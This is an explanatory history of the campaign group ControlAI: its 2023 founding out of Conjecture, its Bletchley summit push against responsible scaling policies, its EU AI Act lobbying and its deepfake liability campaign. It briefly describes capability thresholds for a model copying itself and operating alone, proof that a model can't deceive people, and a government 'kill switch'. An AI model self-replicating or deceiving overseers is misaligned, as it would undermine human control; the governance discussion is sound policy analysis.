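# ControlAI's 2023 launch out of Conjecture and its path to independence

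## How did ControlAI come out of Conjecture, and who founded it?

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. It began in October 2023, about two weeks before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as a campaign by people who worked at Conjecture, a London AI startup. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive, and its staff draft bills, lobby policymakers and make videos in the UK and the US. More than 100 UK lawmakers support its parliamentary campaign, according to the profile *Andrea Miotti* on the group's website.

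Nobody has a precise test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, but Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, needed definitions that states could sign. The paper defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks without being confined to one speciality. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human level in most or all domains, including social skills, strategic planning and AI development. AI development is important in the wider debate because a system better than people at building AI could help to build something stronger still.

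Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. By 2023 this was no longer a fringe worry. That May, the chief executives of the three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is narrower than catastrophe, but campaign writing tends to blur the two. *Taking control*, a policy paper Miotti posted in October 2023 (despite its printed date of 2025), cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for a 10–25% chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe". *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI's later account of its first campaign, presents Amodei's estimate as an admission by all the major labs that AGI has a 10–25% chance of "wiping out humanity".

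### Conjecture in 2023

Conjecture has an unusual background for the parent of an anti-AGI campaign. Two of its three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had helped start EleutherAI in 2020, an online collective that aimed to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 and release the result for free. Its GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were the largest open-source language models of their time. Conjecture's *Our Story* describes EleutherAI as also hosting early discussion of the risks of such models, and dates the company's founding by Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour to March 2022. Outside accounts date it to late 2021, when four people worked there. Leahy became chief executive. Alfour came from theoretical computer science and had already run a software business.

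Conjecture was for-profit from the beginning and was funded by venture capital. Its April 2022 launch announcement, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, listed as backers Nat Friedman, formerly head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; Daniel Gross; Arthur Breitman; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, most of it as commercial investment. By early 2023 it had a little over twenty staff and a transcription product called Verbalize. *Conjecture* (Leahy, 2024), a review of its first two years, still put the staff at twenty and mentioned the company's first enterprise customers.

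In the same review, Leahy wrote that Conjecture had "advised politicians and world leaders". He gave no names, so the claim is hard to assess, but other documents show that the company took politics seriously well before October 2023. In July it published *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), which made recommendations to the new £100 million government body led by the investor Ian Hogarth. It also employed a strategic communications lead, Connor Axiotes, who had handled communications for a member of Parliament and then for the Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank. In a paper for the institute, Axiotes and Bolland (2023) introduced Conjecture as the largest AI safety company in the UK. Some researchers in the field complained that Conjecture was harming their relations with policymakers, though they relied on confidential sources and gave no details.

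Miotti did strategy and policy work at Conjecture, including his 2023 papers. The Org's *Andrea Miotti*, a third-party career profile, says he joined in June 2022 as Head of Strategy and Governance, after nine months as a technology policy consultant in Brussels at BCW, a communications firm. Wikipedia's *Draft:ControlAI*, an unreviewed entry from 2026, gives the same title. His 2023 papers give only his employer, so the exact title rests on these two secondary sources, one of which may have copied the other.

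### Why a research company wanted a campaign

Conjecture's technical work was on what its founders call the control problem, which is how to build AI systems that have known limits to their abilities and do only what their users tell them. Leahy considers this a smaller part of alignment, the problem of making an AI want what people want. He wrote in February 2024 that nobody had solved alignment. Conjecture's approach to the control problem was called Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. Its engineers would break a task into steps that resemble human reasoning, build a component from software and language models to perform each step without error, and then combine those components to do longer tasks. The first ideas dated from the late summer of 2022, but Leahy says the company was not sure this was the right direction until roughly the end of 2023.

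In *Taking control*, Miotti cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Amodei for human-level AI within two or three years. If those forecasts were even roughly right, a company of twenty people that had only just settled on a research direction was not going to finish first at that pace, so something would have to slow the others down.

Conjecture's safety research faced a commercial problem as well as a lack of time. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. They conceded in a footnote that Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's own line of research, and similar safer designs cannot compete with ordinary "black box" systems that have more computing power behind them. Safer designs perform less well, and in an open market customers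 choose the stronger product. On this argument, even complete technical success at Conjecture would have protected nobody while other companies remained free to train larger and more opaque models. The remedy had to come from governments, through a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), with an exception only for the international laboratory. Miotti put that threshold at around the size of ChatGPT.

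This seems a better reason for a campaign than mere impatience, because it follows from the research programme itself. It also coincided with Conjecture's commercial interest, since a cap would have bound its larger rivals first. There is no evidence that this was a motive. Still, it is worth noticing that by February 2024 Leahy was making nearly the opposite case to prospective customers, telling them that CoEm "is the AI businesses actually want to buy". If that was true, the safer design could hold its own in the market after all, and one leg of the argument for a cap looks weaker. (The other leg, that rivals might build AGI before anyone knew how to control it, stands either way.)

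The nearest thing to a contemporary explanation of why the case had to go on billboards, and not just into policy papers, is an October 2023 essay by Leahy and Alfour (credited as "Gabe"). They wrote that in a saner world all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that if it does not stop, there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. When they discussed a pause with politicians, investors and business contacts, they kept hearing that they were a minority voice and that most AI safety people disagreed. They blamed colleagues who privately favoured a halt but publicly supported responsible scaling policies, and called this lying. Under such policies, a developer commits to add safeguards, or to pause, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability.

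The word drew immediate objections. One reader pointed out that a person may want a $20 minimum wage, campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, and deceive nobody. That seems to answer the accusation of dishonesty, but not the tactical complaint that every respectable endorsement of responsible scaling made a halt look more extreme, and that AI companies were using the contrast against Conjecture in its own meetings. The essay reads as if written by people who had concluded that private persuasion was failing and that they needed to be loud.

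### The launch

ControlAI says it was formed in October 2023, but on a page labelled "Nov - Dec 2023". The label cannot mark the start, because the campaign was in the newspapers before the summit on 1 and 2 November. The earliest dated item in ControlAI's own press list is a Guardian article of 20 October. A late October message to supporters from another pressure group, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), also supports the earlier date. It said that the group was running a small billboard campaign in London and that Control AI, as the name was then written, was doing "bigger campaigning" there. It also shared the results of a YouGov poll that Control AI had commissioned.

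The group's first website was online by 18 October. Its address consisted of the words "responsible scaling", the slogan of the policy the group opposed. The About page named no one that day. At about the same time, a hired truck was circling Parliament Square carrying a video screen and the campaign's message, but people who saw it could not learn from the website who was running the campaign.

The campaign did not stay anonymous for long. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, one of the organisations that had proposed responsible scaling policies, noticed that Leahy and Alfour were both reposting the campaign's messages and publicly asked them whether they were connected with it. The researcher had a stake in the matter, since the video on the truck featured the center's head, Paul Christiano. Some readers thought anonymous political speech was legitimate, while others thought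 a group trying to change policy should say who was behind it. Within days, the About page had a new line that identified Miotti as the campaign's director and added that he was also working at Conjecture. The line did not disclose who was funding the campaign. It is not clear whether the researcher's question prompted the change, because the Guardian article appeared in the same few days.

Miotti's papers narrow the date a little further. In mid-October he signed the MAGIC proposal only as a Conjecture employee. *Taking control*, which appeared before the summit, lists his affiliation as "Control AI & Conjecture" and gives a ControlAI email address. The version of his draft treaty posted in November lists only Conjecture, but he had already cited the treaty in *Taking control*, so the text and its affiliation were older and don't show that he had stepped back from the campaign.

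It probably makes more sense to look for a founding period than an exact day. A poll, a truck and a website all take some preparation, so people at Conjecture must have started before 18 October. They can hardly have planned a campaign in this form much earlier than late September, because the Alignment Research Center only published its outline of responsible scaling policies on 26 September. All the dated evidence fits a few weeks of preparation inside Conjecture, followed by a public start in the third week of October.

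### Who founded it

On 20 October the Guardian published an interview with Leahy, who predicted that the summit would achieve very little. The newspaper presented the campaign as his, and readers who had been wondering about the anonymous website took the article as confirmation that he was among those responsible. On 29 October Miotti appeared on the television channel GB News, and ControlAI's press list gives his title for that appearance as "Control AI Director". The group compiled the list later, so on its own it would be weak evidence of his title in October 2023, but it matches the line on the early website.

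ControlAI's staff page currently names one founder, Miotti, whose title is "Founder & CEO". The Wikipedia draft also names him as the only founder and adds that he "previously served" at Conjecture. "Previously" could wrongly suggest that he left Conjecture before starting ControlAI, but in October 2023 he held both jobs at once and said so. *Gabriel Alfour*, another page on ControlAI's site, states that Alfour "helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI", but doesn't specify whether he contributed money, staff, ideas or advice. None of these accounts gives Leahy a role in the founding.

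Later biographies of Leahy at first called him a co-founder of ControlAI, but more recent versions describe him only as having "worked with" the group. They cite the Guardian interview for this, so the change adds no new evidence about 2023. Leahy had previously been an adviser when he joined ControlAI's staff in 2026. That is a smaller role than the Guardian interview suggested, though larger than the one he has in the group's own account of its founding.

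The documents closest to the event are the amended About page, Miotti's double affiliation in *Taking control*, and the Guardian interview. They agree with each other better than the later accounts do. Miotti ran the campaign day to day, and Leahy, his boss at Conjecture, spoke for it to the press. A newspaper could reasonably call it Leahy's campaign, and Miotti could reasonably call himself its founder, since he ran it and went on to build an organisation out of it. Alfour's help is also consistent with this account, since he had just co-written the essay that set out the campaign's grievance.

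Miotti's title of director in October 2023 shows that he was in charge, but not that he founded ControlAI. The idea may have come from him, Leahy or Alfour, or from an argument among the three of them at Conjecture. It is also not known whether Leahy approved the campaign as chief executive, using company time and investors' money, or supported it in a personal capacity.

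## What did ControlAI want from the Bletchley summit, and did it get it?

ControlAI wanted the governments at Bletchley to refuse to endorse responsible scaling policies and to start work on a treaty that would stop companies from building AGI. ControlAI later claimed success on scaling policies. The summit's declaration left them out, but the British government had promoted them the week before and gave them a session on the first day. No government agreed to the treaty.

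### How a responsible scaling policy works

When the campaign began, Anthropic was the only major developer with a responsible scaling policy. The general idea came from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an outline by METR, which was then the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center.

Anthropic (2023) turned this into a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 covers systems that plainly can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. Such a model might produce information about bioweapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It also reaches level 3 if it shows early signs of being able to copy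 itself and operate alone, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a fixed list of tasks. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. Effective computing power counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase, so that a model shouldn't go from harmless to dangerous between two rounds of testing.

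If a model triggers a level 3 test during training and the level 3 safeguards are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues. If they aren't ready, it pauses training and checks whether the test was too cautious. If the danger looks real, training stays paused until the safeguards exist. If the model has already gone past the threshold, staff lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. The safeguards for training at level 3 are mostly about security. Criminals should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and even a hostile state should find the theft expensive. Before release, outside experts must also try hard to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail.

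Anthropic had not written the rules for level 4, but it promised to define that level before training a level 3 model. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". Its board could change the policy after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company could imagine loosening the rules a great deal in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards a global catastrophe.

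### The dispute

ControlAI said these policies would let AI companies scale up "without limits or guardrails". This was wrong about Anthropic's policy, which did have limits, although Anthropic had written them and could change them.

*Taking control*, which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, also of ControlAI, makes a better version of the objection. They objected mainly to where the policies put the burden of proof. A nuclear operator has to show that a reactor is safe before switching it on, whereas a scaling policy lets a developer carry on until a test shows that its model is dangerous, which may be too late if the danger is extinction. They added that no outsider enforces the policies, that nobody has safeguards for AGI, and that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities to test for. Anthropic conceded a good deal of this. It did not expect its tests to be comprehensive, and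 it had no finished plan for level 4.

Miotti and Wasil overstated parts of their case. They wrote that scaling policies need not specify whether a company will pause, but Anthropic's did. They also wrote that a company could break its policy at its own discretion if it was worried about a competitor, but Anthropic said it would use its emergency exception only in consultation with governments.

Three well-known defenders, none of them neutral, replied to such criticism in October 2023. Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into scaling policies. He thought governments would not yet accept a permanent stop. In his plan, companies would make commitments first and governments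 would then turn them into law. Hubinger posted this on 14 October, a few days before the earliest sign of ControlAI's website, so the argument was already under way when the campaign joined it.

Paul Christiano, whom the campaign had featured on its truck, conceded more in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He agreed that voluntary policies can't replace regulation, and that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause at once. He thought that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction, and that the name "responsible scaling policy" might be a mistake. He worried that if large training runs stopped only in Western countries, and chip production continued, developers could catch up quickly later, or the work could move to countries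 with laxer rules.

Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, went further still, writing in *We're not ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He supported scaling policies as a compromise that people who didn't share his fears could also accept. He also thought a US law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good, which is close to the first step in Miotti and Wasil's plan.

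The two sides disagreed less about the danger than about politics. The defenders expected company policies to make regulation more likely, while ControlAI expected governments to accept those policies instead of regulating. Hubinger's prediction has not held up especially well. At the start of 2025, a reader who still found his post mostly reasonable wrote that the plan now looked worse, because Anthropic had not yet added its level 4 requirements and durable US regulation seemed unlikely.

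Responsible scaling policies spread, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consisted mainly of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and its notes on the safety levels were in an appendix.

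### What Miotti and Wasil proposed instead

*Taking control* has three proposals. The most important is Miotti's cap on computing power, which here has two thresholds. The upper one is the familiar 10^24 operations, above which only MAGIC could train models. Below the lower one, the "danger threshold", nothing would change, and Miotti and Wasil expected most AI development to fall there. In between, a developer would need a regulator's approval. They gave no figure for the danger threshold, so it's hard to tell how many companies would have needed approval. MAGIC would adjust both thresholds over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. (The paper has the dangers of a badly chosen cap the wrong way round: it warns that a threshold set too low could let someone build AGI outside MAGIC.)

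To get approval, a developer would have to prove that its system was safe before building it. Miotti and Wasil suggested, for example, that a company might have to show how its model reaches conclusions, that the model can't deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They admitted that nobody knew how to provide this kind of proof, so in practice the approval stage would have worked as a second ban until somebody found out. This is the biggest difference from Anthropic's scheme, which starts from the same gap in the science but would let training continue until a warning sign appeared.

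The last proposal was MAGIC itself, on a closed site with an isolated network and security clearances. MAGIC would also help governments build a "kill switch": staff who watch for danger, a direct line to the companies, and the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would practise using it every few months. In one suggested drill, OpenAI would withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

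ControlAI's timetable was very ambitious. The US or the UK would impose a national cap first, perhaps by executive order. A second summit, six months after Bletchley, would consider a treaty, and most major AI powers would have signed it within a year.

Miotti and Wasil also said in advance how they would judge the summit. An "insufficient" result meant voluntary measures that rely on companies to govern themselves. An "adequate" result required everyone attending to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk and to agree in principle to limit scaling. An "excellent" result required concrete limits and a commitment to end the race to AGI.

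### The campaign in London

Leahy, one of only about 100 people invited to the summit, put the case more bluntly in his Guardian interview of 20 October. *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) reports that he accused powerful tech companies of trying to "capture" the meeting. He believed that heads of government were about to agree on a style of regulation that would let companies go on developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked. The online version, *Sunak's global AI safety summit risks achieving very little, warns tech boss* (The Guardian, 2023), reports his call for a complete moratorium on developing AGI and connects it with the Control AI campaign.

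Like Leahy, Amba Kak thought the industry had too much influence. The AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress* quotes Kak, who runs the institute, describing "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She was concerned that power was concentrated in a few tech companies. Her complaint suggests that Leahy's was more than the grievance of a smaller competitor.

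The campaign's other methods were the video truck around Parliament Square, television appearances and the YouGov poll. According to Campaign for AI Safety, 74% of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The executive summary of *Taking control* lists the 74% alongside results from American polls as evidence of what "the British and American public" think. Only the appendix makes clear that three of the five figures are American.

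Other groups also campaigned around the summit. PauseAI (2023), a protest group, called a demonstration at Bletchley Park for 1 November to demand an immediate and indefinite pause. On 2 November a group called The Citizens aimed online adverts at people in and around the venue. According to its *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023), the adverts used AI-generated images to accuse Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of letting tech platforms control him. Because so many groups were pressing the same few politicians in the same fortnight, it is difficult to credit any result to one of them.

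### The four claimed achievements

ControlAI's account of the campaign lists four achievements, the first being that it "made AI a frontpage topic" among British journalists. ControlAI can fairly say that it added to the coverage, which included the Guardian interview, but "made" is too strong. A month before ControlAI appeared, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described a "massive debate" that had followed a March open letter calling for a six-month pause. A summit hosted by the prime minister would also have made the front pages anyway. Other campaigners got coverage too. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), a list kept for a separate open letter, has at least 27 online items from the week of the summit, including an exclusive in the Financial Times.

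The claim that it "reversed" the endorsement of scaling policies is the weakest of the four. On 27 October, more than a week into the campaign, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what companies' safety policies might contain. The first of its nine practices is "responsible capability scaling", and the description fits Anthropic's policy closely: risk thresholds, safeguards for each threshold, and preparations to pause if the safeguards are missing. The guide says that the practices are in no order of importance and that it should not be read as policy that companies must follow. But the accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, picked out responsible capability scaling as "a new framework for managing frontier AI risk". Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was "heartened"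 that the British government had advocated the approach.

The government kept the idea on the agenda at the summit itself. On 1 November, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a roundtable on how developers should "scale capability responsibly". The summary in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) credits companies with "significant progress" on such policies, but calls them "just the baseline" and says governments still need to regulate.

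ControlAI supports its claim by saying that Sunak refused to use the term when asked directly, but it doesn't say who asked him or when. He may well have refused, and the term does not appear in his speech of 26 October. But the government's phrase was "responsible capability scaling", not "responsible scaling policy", so he could have avoided the second while his ministers promoted the first. Miotti and Wasil had treated the two phrases as synonyms, and by that standard the endorsement was still in place.

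ControlAI's claim about the summit's communiqué is better supported. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November, does not mention scaling or scaling policies. It does encourage developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", which fairly describes the purpose of a scaling policy. ControlAI says that it "ensured" the omission, but its account offers no evidence of this, such as an earlier draft that endorsed scaling policies or an official who remembered removing an endorsement. The US, China and 26 other countries all had to accept the text, so it might have left out a contested company policy anyway.

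The remaining claim, that Sunak "gave speech recognizing AI as major extinction risk", leaves out his qualifications. Sunak (2023) quoted the May statement on extinction in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, and The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) took its headline from that passage. But he also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, said that some experts think it will never happen, and placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". On policy, he agreed with the campaign that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but his remedy was a government institute to test models, and he said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

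It's also doubtful that ControlAI put extinction into the speech, since the government was already interested in existential risk. Sunak had promised to look into existential risk from AI earlier in 2023, and *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* had already credited that promise to the Center for AI Safety, among others. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told PoliticsHome that the government's original proposal for the summit was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". The government broadened the agenda over the summer, before ControlAI existed.

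The summit fell short of the standard Miotti and Wasil had set beforehand for an "adequate" outcome. The declaration contains a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but no mention of extinction and no agreement to limit scaling. Governments did not agree to a compute cap or to the creation of MAGIC. They did agree with companies that states would help test new models before release, which goes a little beyond letting companies govern themselves.

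Participants at the summit did at least discuss some of what ControlAI wanted. The roundtable on losing control of AI considered "potentially even a pause" in parts of frontier development. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants also discussed whether developers should have to prove some models safe before deploying them, with the models presumed dangerous until then. Miotti and Wasil's second proposal was similar, but it would also have applied before training. The participants left the question for later summits in South Korea and France.

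## Why did it turn to the EU AI Act and then to deepfakes?

Money was one reason ControlAI moved so quickly from one cause to the next. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the AI safety community*, wrote that the group started with short-lived campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", which dealt with extinction risks "but also many other things". But in each case, ControlAI wanted the law to bind the companies that develop AI models, not only the people and businesses that use them.

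### The fight over foundation models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first draft mostly regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other businesses build their applications on. Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member states' governments.

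Those talks broke down on 10 November, eight days after the Bletchley summit. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of the meeting. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising young developers, had lobbied against the rules. In a joint paper about a week later, the three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, under which developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits. At first there would be no penalties for breaking a code.

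ControlAI had just spent a month attacking company-written safety policies, so it already knew the issue. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that the proposal would leave the most powerful and dangerous AI unregulated. It also argues that the proposal would hurt startups, because a small firm that built an application on someone else's model would be "entirely liable" for harm the model caused. The second argument was shrewder, since the three governments presented themselves as defenders of European startups, and far more startups use foundation models than develop them.

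The campaign's wording was less careful. ControlAI defined foundation models as general-purpose models with capabilities "which their developers cannot predict", which puts the danger into the definition. It also called the proposal an exemption, although developers would still have had to follow a code of conduct. (With no penalties, the difference might not have amounted to much.)

Negotiators reached a deal on the Act late on 8 December. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which is presumed of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them (including by trying to break their safeguards), reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the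 models from theft. The Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. ControlAI says the Act "fully passed" that day, but the member states did not give final approval until May.

### Did ControlAI defeat the exemption?

ControlAI lists two achievements for this campaign. It says that it "drove media and public attention" to the proposal and "defeated" the exemption.

The three governments lost the main point, because the final law has binding duties and fines for developers, but they got some of what they wanted. Most models fall below the threshold and face fairly light duties, and developers of the largest ones can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which is loosely related to the codes in the joint paper. The law was also far from ControlAI's own policy. Miotti's treaty would have banned companies from training any model above 10^24 operations. The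 EU's strictest duties start at ten times that figure, and companies that accept them can keep training larger models.

It's hard to tell how much ControlAI contributed even to this result. The Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models four months before ControlAI existed, and its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, would not accept self-regulation instead. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 pause letter, had been lobbying in Brussels since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Academics published open letters against the joint paper. ControlAI was a few weeks old and based in a country that had left the EU. In its account, ControlAI does not name a lawmaker it persuaded, an article it prompted or a line of the text it changed. The Parliament's existing position probably explains most of the outcome, and ControlAI was one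 of many groups and individuals on the winning side.

ControlAI had commissioned a poll in Britain before Bletchley, but there is no sign that it did so for the EU campaign, and its account of that campaign doesn't mention one.

### What the deepfake campaign demanded

The next campaign began in December 2023, but the idea was older. ControlAI's press list includes a headline from 24 October about voters who wanted to ban deepfakes and stop AI from becoming smarter than people. ControlAI's YouGov poll was circulating that week, so the group probably knew before Bletchley that a ban on deepfakes would be popular.

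ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as an AI-generated voice, image or video made without the subject's consent that a reasonable person would mistake for real. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage because it leaves out obvious caricatures and anything the subject agreed to. The group was concerned with sexual images, fraud and misinformation.

Its main demand was liability along the whole supply chain. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* describes a chain from a few companies that supply AI systems to an enormous number of possible users. Police can't watch billions of people, but a government can regulate a few suppliers. Everyone along the chain would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes, much as societies already expect with malware and child sexual abuse material. ControlAI drafted bills along these lines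 for both the UK and the US.

The group said that no law effectively limited the creation and circulation of deepfakes. That claim was too strong for Britain, where the Online Safety Act had made sharing a sexual deepfake without consent a specific crime in England and Wales from the end of January 2024. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* more accurately accepted that existing law slowed the sharing of such images, and asked for liability to cover their production as well.

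### Allies and results

Polls supported ControlAI's position, with 86% of UK respondents in favor of a ban and 5% opposed. This is strong evidence that people dislike deepfakes, but much weaker evidence that they had thought about whether a company should be liable when a stranger misuses its image generator.

ControlAI says that 64 UK legislators from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved parliaments endorsed its policy, including the Labour MPs Sarah Owen and Stephen Timms and the Conservatives Caroline Nokes and Anna Firth. The group also asked MPs to table an amendment it had written, and it reports that a motion in the Scottish Parliament supported it by name. This support was a real achievement for an organisation a few months old, and it is easier to check than the group's claims about Bletchley or Brussels. The campaign didn't produce a law, however. The government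 promised in April 2024 to make creating sexual deepfakes a crime, but the bill to do so fell when Sunak called an election in May. ControlAI says its campaign ended in June.

The group also says it "spearheaded" a global coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*, however, the institute launched the campaign in February 2024 and Control AI was one of several supporters. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations. The two groups used nearly identical definitions of a deepfake and the same two statistics, so they may well have written the material together. On the public record, though, the institute has the better claim to have led the coalition. The institute also did much of the detailed work on legislation. In May 2024 it compared the leading bills in Congress and recommended amendments,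 arguing that the core of the problem was the developers whose models made deepfakes possible.

In February 2024, an open letter organised by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, appeared under the same title as ControlAI's policy page. It called for governments to make AI companies prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, which was also ControlAI's central demand. Several hundred people signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so the demand had support well beyond ControlAI.

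### Leahy's case for starting with deepfakes

The people behind the campaign expected AI to kill everyone, so their half-year on deepfakes still needs explaining. Leahy gave his reasons for starting with deepfakes in January 2024, shortly before he spoke at an event alongside the World Economic Forum in Davos. TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes* introduces him as the head of Conjecture and doesn't mention ControlAI, but he and the campaign proposed much the same thing.

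Leahy argued that deepfakes and AGI are two examples of the same problem, in which developers have no reason to care about the harm their products do to other people. Punishing users does not change this, because the next version of the tool will reach more users. He therefore wanted anyone who develops, distributes or hosts a system that can produce deepfakes to be liable for the harm, and possibly to face criminal charges. This went further than ControlAI's "reasonable steps" standard, because a company that had been careful could defend itself under that standard but perhaps not under his.

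TIME's interviewer asked how a court would find the developer of a deepfake tool, since an image rarely shows which system produced it. Leahy replied that the law need not catch every case. He argued that a researcher who posts a better deepfake tool online currently runs no risk, and that even a modest chance of punishment would affect the decision to post it. This is a reasonable argument, but the threat would deter anonymous programmers who release free software less than companies with assets and reputations, and those programmers are an important part of the deepfake problem.

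Politically, the argument was that nearly everyone already agrees deepfakes are bad. Leahy called liability for them "a very politically popular position". Once a government held developers responsible for deepfakes, it would have the law, and perhaps the habit, it needed to do the same for a harm that most people still found hard to imagine.

There is a gap between those two steps. Liability works after the harm is done, when a victim can sue and a court can punish someone to deter others, but after an extinction no one would be left to do either. Leahy seems to have seen this, because for AGI he proposed a cap on computing power instead. He argued that a cap was enforceable because only a few companies could run the largest experiments, all of them in law-abiding Western countries. Makers of deepfake tools are numerous and often hard to trace. Deepfakes were politically easier to address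 than AGI but in some ways harder to police, so success or failure with them might not have taught governments much about AGI.

Leahy thought humanity might have "one year, two years, five years", and did not think it had ten. If he was right, a small group that spent months campaigning for a first step had to get to the second quickly. He called both the deepfake proposal and the compute cap first steps, and said he worried about laws that had symbolic value but did nothing.

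### Did the later laws reach developers?

The main laws that followed mostly cover the people who make and share deepfakes. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This closed a gap ControlAI had complained about, where sharing such an image was illegal but creating it was not. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, had pressed for the change with her own bill, and nothing on record connects it to ControlAI's draft.

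In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, but it places no duty on the company whose model made the image.

Some lawmakers have targeted toolmakers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the state passed in March 2024 to protect musicians, covers people who distribute software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Both measures depend on a tool's purpose, so they don't cover developers of general-purpose models that can produce deepfakes, whom ControlAI and Leahy most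 wanted to reach. If the campaign was meant to establish that companies must answer for whatever their models make possible, these laws did not do so.

### The charge of deception

The sharpest criticism came later, from people who share ControlAI's fears about extinction. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. In the comments under Alfour's 2026 essay, *The Spectre haunting the AI safety community*, he objected specifically to the deepfake campaign. He thought it exaggerated the importance of deepfakes, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered a mood instead of arguments. He also guessed that it was in bad faith, because he would be surprised if ControlAI's leaders really thought deepfakes were so bad and suspected that they mostly wanted to slow down AI. In his view, if there were no extinction risk, heavily regulating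 AI because of deepfakes would plainly fail a cost-benefit test.

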